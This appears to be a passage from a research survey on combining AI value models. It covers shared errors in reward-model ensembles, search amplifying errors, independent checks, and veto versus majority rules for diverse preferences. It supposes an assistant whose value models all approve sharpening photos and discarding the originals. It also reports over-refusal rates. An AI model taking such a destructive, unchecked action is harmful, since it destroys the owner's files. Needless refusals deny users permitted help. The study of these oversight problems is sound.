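In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of whether disagreement between the models in an ensemble shows where the ensemble is wrong, using reward models for summaries. They needed to know the correct judgements exactly, so they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its judgements as correct. They then trained an ensemble on a sample of those judgements and compared the ensemble's disagreement with its error.

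The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. Later work is a little more favourable. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), on reward models that grade each step of a solution, found that disagreement adds useful information to a single model's own uncertainty.

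Afrin and Shihab show that adding more judges can reduce the error of their average score only down to a limit. They split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part that is private to that judge. Averaging shrinks only the private part, which is also the only part that causes disagreement. Suppose four judges have private errors with a variance of 4 and no shared error. Their expected disagreement, measured as the variance between their scores, is 3, and their average score has an error variance of 1. If the error is instead all shared, with the same variance, the judges never disagree, but their average score has an error variance of 4.

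The proof that scores cannot reveal a shared error takes one line. Let judge $j$ give action $a$ the score $q(a)+e_j(a)$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e_j$ is the judge's error. For any function $h$,

$$q(a) + e_j(a) = \big[q(a)+h(a)\big] + \big[e_j(a)-h(a)\big]$$

The same scores therefore fit a world in which the true quality is higher by $h$ and every judge's error is lower by $h$. In the opening section, all four value models gave a score of 12 to sharpening the photographs and discarding the originals. Those scores fit both a true value of 12 with no errors and a true value of −20 with an error of 32 in every model. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases, whether it uses the agreement rule, the minimum or the average. To distinguish them, operators need either evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how its errors behave.

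### How searching makes shared errors worse

A system that compares many candidates tends to pick ones whose value its judges overestimate. Suppose it generates $K$ candidates and picks the one with the highest average score. If large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score overstates its quality, on average, by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

plus any constant error that affects every answer to the prompt equally. Here $v$ is the variance of the error in the average score, or an upper limit on it. The chance that one candidate's error exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2v}$, and the bound is the value of $t$ at which $K$ times this chance equals 1. The winner's true quality also falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound on average.

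A larger effective number of judges allows a search over more candidates at the same bound. Since $v$ is a single judge's error variance divided by $J_{\text{eff}}$, the bound for an ensemble at $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ candidates equals the bound for one judge at $K$. If one judge reaches a given level at 1,000 candidates, ten judges with a correlation of 0.6 reach it at about 49,000, and ten independent judges reach it at 10³⁰.

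These results are about average scores, but they partly apply to unanimity too. The lowest score can't exceed the average, so the limit on overstatement also covers a system that picks the candidate with the highest minimum score. If every model rates a bad action above the default, their average score for it is also above the default's. Suppose an action is worse than the default by two standard deviations of one model's error, and ten models have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.6. One model wrongly rates the action above the default 2.3% of the time. The average score is wrongly above the default's 0.6% of the time, so all ten models make this mistake together at most that often.

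The limit on lost quality doesn't carry over to a unanimity rule. If even one model badly underrates the best candidate, that candidate's minimum score will be low and the system may reject it. Adding models makes this more likely. Afrin and Shihab's mathematics therefore supports the rule's safety but not its usefulness.

The bound for averages assumes that errors are as rare among the candidates a search finds as they were when measured. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can break this assumption by moving the system towards answers where the judges are less reliable.

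Their tests on real models were small. In one, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. When judges picked the best of 32 answers, using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement of that answer's score by 33% with one text generator and 46% with another, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. Another reward model provided the quality scores. Each ensemble also used different judges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of judges.

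The second test used 120 school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each, and at least one was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct answer on 12 problems, and choosing the one with the highest minimum score gave 13. The best single reward model, which the researchers had selected using other problems, got 9. The sample is too small to rank these rules. When the researchers averaged over every possible choice of reward model, five beat one by only about 3 percentage points.

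### What contradictions can reveal

Models' answers to logically linked questions can sometimes expose a shared error, which scores for separate actions can't do. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave two models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Detecting this error doesn't require knowing which claim is true.

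Other shared errors produce no contradiction. Both models may accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. Their answers are then consistent and look exactly like agreement on the truth. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6%, but the other four errors go undetected. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can do better using only the models' verdicts, unless it makes assumptions about which claims are true.

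Researchers tested 15 open models on five sets of claims about facts, texts and film reviews. Models tend to answer yes too often, which produces many contradictions, so the researchers adjusted for this. After the adjustment, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone could prove a rate of 2% to 11%.

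A low count of contradictions is weak evidence of safety. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently removes the contradictions but may leave the errors, which then become flips. For example, the four value models that approve of discarding the original photographs might consistently deny that doing so would upset the owner. The method also guarantees nothing when both claims in a pair can be false or both can be true, which happens with some questions about values. An owner may be neither pleased nor displeased by a change.

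Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to find false claims among those that two models both accepted. It used the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its answer. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it rated a false claim as more likely to be false than a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On datasets it had not trained on, this fell to 64%, and for some pairs of models it did worse than guessing.

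A classifier that read only the better of the two models did slightly better than the one that read both, so the latter's success did not come from comparing them. Ranking the claims with classifiers trained only to tell true from false did better still, at 90%. Where no labels for shared errors were available, reviewing the accepted claims that the classifiers were least sure about was useful. About 23% of the least certain 10% were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims.

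### Making errors less alike

Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different developers lowered the correlation between two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' activations and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who built the models.

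Diversity still helps when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Chen found that a varied group of models beat a group with more similar errors when the models in both were equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues also got better results from ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds, though some bad behaviors remained. But their reward models all learned from the same human comparisons, and models from different companies probably learn from much of the same public text, so these studies don't show what would happen if the training data were truly different.

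Judging claims from models' activations instead of their written answers can improve accuracy without making the models' errors more independent. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims this way, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this drop came from greater accuracy, and the errors were at least as correlated as before.

A check that uses different evidence can be valuable even if it is unreliable. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and in 10% of cases if they always fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a method that fails under different conditions to a more reliable one that has the same weaknesses as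 existing methods.

The same reasoning applies to the five models that share a blind spot on 2% of bad actions. Adding a sixth model with the same blind spot would leave the rate of missed bad actions at 2%, even if that model made no other errors. Adding an independent check that misses 30% of bad actions would cut the rate to 0.6%. For the photo archive, that check could be a simple program that confirms every original file still exists after an edit. The program doesn't rely on a model of the owner's values, so it would catch the destructive sharpening however highly the value models rated it. However, this kind of check only works for harms that somebody thought of in advance.

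### Checking agreement from outside

The only general way to measure a shared error is to compare the ensemble with something outside it. Afrin and Shihab show that a single imperfect reference is not enough, because its own mistakes look like errors that all the judges share. Two references solve this problem if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They consider an exact checker, such as a program that verifies an answer, and a separate judge the most credible pair. Two related language models would be a poor choice. They also compared two reward models from different families as references. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended requests.

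For most questions about values, a person has to judge whether the models are right. An assistant that asks its owner only when its value models disagree will never ask about the errors they share, so it also needs to ask about a random sample of the actions they all approve. If the owner checks 150 of these approvals and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such approvals are wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 are wrong would take about 30,000 checks without a mistake. Few owners would do that many, so random checks can find common shared errors but can't rule out rare and catastrophic ones.

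The sample also has to resemble the actions the system will later take. Checks on ordinary proposals are weak evidence about an action selected by searching through thousands of candidates, so a reviewer should sample from the selected actions. Reviewers can share the models' errors too. If people slightly prefer longer summaries and the reward models learned that preference from them, the same people will probably approve the long summaries that the models choose.

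## How often people's values agree, and what vetoes cost

Even error-free value models could block almost every action if they represent people who want different things. Suppose each person would approve of 90% of the actions a system proposes, and their approvals are independent. A group of ten would then unanimously approve of 35% of the actions ($0.9^{10}$), and a group of fifty would unanimously approve of 0.5%.

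Real people tend to object to the same things. Suppose instead that 85% of actions are uncontroversial, and each person approves of 99% of those. The other 15% are contentious, and each person approves of 39% of them. Each person still approves of 90% of actions overall, but any two people's approvals now have a correlation of about 0.5.

| Share of actions that pass | 10 people | 50 people | 1,000 people |
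|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve, independent approvals | 35% | 0.5% | almost none |
| All must approve, correlated approvals | 77% | 51% | 0.004% |
| Four fifths must approve, independent approvals | 93% | 99% | almost all |
| Four fifths must approve, correlated approvals | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Correlation between people's values makes a veto workable for fifty people but not for a thousand, because in a large group somebody has an unusual objection to nearly everything. A thousand people would unanimously approve at least half the uncontroversial actions only if each person objected to no more than 0.07% of them. When values are correlated, requiring four-fifths approval passes the uncontroversial actions and blocks the contentious ones, whatever the size of the group. But it also lets the majority overrule up to a fifth of the people, even on an action that harms only them.

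### What people agree about

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that various qualities were important in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16, while value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Because participants chose their own conversation topics, PRISM doesn't show how often people agree about the same answer.

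OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged the same answers. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, mostly on subjective matters. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a language model applying its Model Spec, the document describing how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

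If ten people each agreed with the ranking independently 80% of the time, all ten would agree with it only 11% of the time. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, which may have raised the 80% rate.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons behind these participants' rankings. For each of 986 prompts, people rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Many criteria conflicted. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid unrequested moral or religious commentary, while another was to include relevant Islamic context. Still, for about 95% of the prompts, the researchers could select four highly rated criteria that were compatible.

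This suggests that even contested questions often have answers many people would accept. But Hitzig and colleagues selected criteria by average rating, so a minority may have objected to some of them. In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on the criteria matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs of answers, but matched individuals' choices only a little over 60% of the time. A value model can therefore represent a group fairly well and still predict poorly whether a particular member would object.

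Splitting people by country wouldn't remove most of this disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to everyday prompts, including answers written to reflect opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones. In every country, preferences centred on balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly in each direction. Smaller groups can be divided too. *CommunityBench* (2026) collects 12,149 questions from 6,919 communities and reports an average preference entropy of 1.54. In bits, that is about as much disagreement as if nearly three options were equally popular.

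The range of proposals also matters, because an agreement rule can approve only what the system proposes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the values expressed by 21 language models in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. More varied proposals could help a system find an answer that everyone accepts. They would also reveal disagreements that go unnoticed when a survey offers only answers with similar values.

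### Careless labels and real differences

Some disagreement comes from raters who misread a question or overlook a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much, using two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five raters each. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

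The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes. One disagreement could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The last row is the closest to careless labelling, since raters can miss errors, but they can also see an error and disagree about how serious it is. Most of the other causes are differences in taste or in how people read the request, and few would justify a veto. Someone who prefers the shorter of two answers may be content with either, so the rate of disagreement over comparisons probably overstates how often anyone would reject an answer outright. Strong preferences for opposite answers are better evidence of conflict,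 and they occurred in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Developers often remove such conflicts from the data before training. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples on which raters strongly disagreed, and reward models are commonly trained on the majority's choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the training data included every rater's label, so dissenters would have no veto in an ensemble of such models.

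Disagreement looks much more common on a finer scale. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. That counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement, and the answers came from a model without safety training, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Some groups differed systematically. Men, for instance, rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. But agreement within each group was also modest, so one value model per demographic group would miss much of the variation.

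Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping only the examples on which all raters agree. Toxicity fell by 0.242 in models trained on every rating, by 0.158 in those trained on majority votes, and by 0.039 in those trained only on unanimous ratings. Some of this difference probably comes from having less data, because if ratings differ in 85% of cases, only about one example in seven is left. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of requiring unanimity.

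Careless errors do more damage under a veto, where any one slip can block an action, than under an average, which reduces the effect of random slips. If each of fifty people objects by mistake 2% of the time, at least one will do so in 64% of cases. Asking objectors to confirm could reduce that to 2% of cases, if their second answers were independent of their first. Asking for reasons also helps to separate slips from values. In the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released, annotators explained 44% of their choices, and reviewers audited the explanations.

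### Training for the worst-served group

A single reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons can badly misrepresent a minority. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B nine times out of ten, and the other 10% prefer B nine times out of ten. Overall, A wins 82% of the comparisons. A reward model that fits these data perfectly will predict that a member of the minority has an 82% chance of choosing A, when the true chance is 10%.

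Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, generalise this point. Let $\phi^*$ be the reward parameters that best fit the whole population and $\phi_u^*$ those that fit group $u$. They prove that

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features the model uses. The mismatch can be largest for small groups with unusual preferences, and more data won't remove it. It follows that a policy trained on the single reward falls short of the policy that would be best for group $u$.

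Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It is a good reason not to pool the data, but no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things, so their own method can't close the gap completely either. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a number of groups and give each its own reward model.
2. Assign each person to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's comparisons, then retrain each reward model on its members' data. Repeat until the assignments stop changing.
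3. Find the group that gets the lowest average reward from the current policy.
4. Train the policy for one step to raise that group's reward, with a KL penalty. Return to step 3.

MaxMin-RLHF applies worst-case aggregation to groups of people rather than to guesses about one person. In a small test on film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The test was easy because neither group cared about the quality the other wanted.

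In a larger test, GPT-4 played users from pairs of groups with different preferences. With ten majority users for each minority user, the single reward model correctly predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 also compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. Each cell gives the trained policy's win rate for the first group, then the second. In the last column, the second group is the minority.

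| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the last column, without lowering the majority's. But its reward models appear to have been trained on data from equal numbers of users in each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the second group gained only 2 to 8 points, on a test of 50 questions.

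*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) criticises the method for cases where the minority is scarce in the data, because it then gives priority to the group whose reward model is based on the least evidence. The paper proposes letting the groups' reward models share a learned representation. The original method also needs the groups' reward models to score from the same zero point. Otherwise, a group whose model happened to give low scores would control the training even if the policy already served that group well.

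Other critics reject the goal of helping the worst-off group first. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends maximising users' average utility, which it derives from widely accepted axioms. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for respecting majority preferences. It points out that ordinary training on human feedback can favour an answer that most people don't prefer, and it proposes a randomised voting rule to correct this. Both approaches could leave a small group badly off.

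Even average utility is hard to maximise from people's comparisons, because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that no method can always find the best average from such data, and that Nash learning comes as close as any method can in the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it, and looks for one that covers many overlapping groups at once. Training separately for every combination of $K$ groups could require solving up to $2^K$ learning problems.

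### Between a veto and a majority

MaxMin-RLHF and a veto differ most when no option satisfies everybody. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that maximizing the lowest score is nearly the same as requiring every score to clear a threshold close to the highest minimum any policy can reach. A veto sets the threshold at the default instead. If the best available plan leaves one group 0.5 below the default, a veto blocks it, while MaxMin-RLHF adopts it unless doing nothing is among its options. If the best plan leaves every group at least 4 above the default, a veto permits it but also permits plans that give some groups almost no improvement.

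Majority and supermajority rules limit what a small group can block. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes each voting rule by the approval it requires and the share of options that a group of a given size can veto. If fifty people vote and 80% must approve, a group of ten or fewer can't block anything, however strongly its members object.

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) applies a compromise called the proportional veto core to AI policies. It lets x% of the people veto x% of the options. In a group of ten, one person could therefore exclude roughly the tenth of the options they rank lowest, but not everything they dislike. This protection depends on which options are listed. If somebody adds many terrible options, a minority may use up its vetoes on those and have none left for a realistic option that would harm it. One variant in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* requires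 half the people to approve and lets a fifth of them veto a quarter of the options. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) provides an adjustable setting that trades majority power against minority protection.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) compared unanimity with majority voting in simulated negotiations. Over 18 games, unanimity reduced the rate of harmful exclusion by 41.7 percentage points. But it led to change in only two of 24 runs, both times to the benefit of all sides. Some agreements failed more because of how information was presented than because interests conflicted. In 60 further games under unanimity, 26 mutually beneficial deals passed only when the agents saw certain counts as well as a reminder of the voting threshold, and one passed only without the counts. The agents were language models, so people might behave differently.

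The right rule may also depend on whose interests are at stake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that copyright holders might have a veto over copying their work even when most people would benefit from it, and that judgements about harm should give extra weight to the people who are worst off. In the photo archive, a relative could reasonably have a veto over publishing pictures of themselves but not over captions on pictures of other people. Limiting vetoes like this keeps down the number of people who can block any one action, which is the factor that matters most in the arithmetic.

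### Vetoes in deployed systems

AI companies already combine value models in ways that resemble a veto. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta used two because the goals conflict and a single model might confuse them. For answer $g$ to prompt $p$, training used the score

$$R(g \mid p) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(g \mid p) & \text{if } p \text{ is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}}(g \mid p) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}}(g \mid p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

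On Meta's safety test, blocking the answers below the threshold stopped 55% of the unsafe ones, but 11% of the blocked answers were safe.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a graded veto that OpenAI used in training GPT-5. The veto multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward and a borderline answer loses part of its reward. The scores below are invented to show how the two rules differ.

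| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Llama 2, untagged prompt | Llama 2, tagged prompt | OpenAI's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

On an untagged prompt, the Llama 2 rule favours the full instructions because they meet the threshold. On a tagged prompt, it scores general guidance no higher than a bare refusal. The product favours general guidance in both cases.

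Even when trained on all of Meta's safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the ordinary requests in the helpfulness tests, and its average helpfulness score did not fall. Meta measured helpfulness with its own reward model, which could have missed some losses. Wrong refusals were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a sweet called Christmas Crack. The average loss of helpfulness from vetoes therefore depends heavily on how many requests fall near the boundary between harmless and harmful.

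OpenAI's results suggest that how much helpfulness a veto loses also depends on what replaces the blocked answer. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned from the graded reward. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the second version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the first, and found the second more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI's automatic grader also reported a large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests, but some of that gain arose because both the training reward and the grader gave credit for safe alternatives. The human result is better evidence, since the reviewers judged safety for themselves without seeing OpenAI's policy.

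These systems require only two scores to be acceptable, and both reflect rules written by one company. Neither report tests what would happen if each group of users had its own value model and veto. Political and sexual content would be good topics for such a test, because they are among the areas where participants in OpenAI's survey disagreed most with the company's rules.
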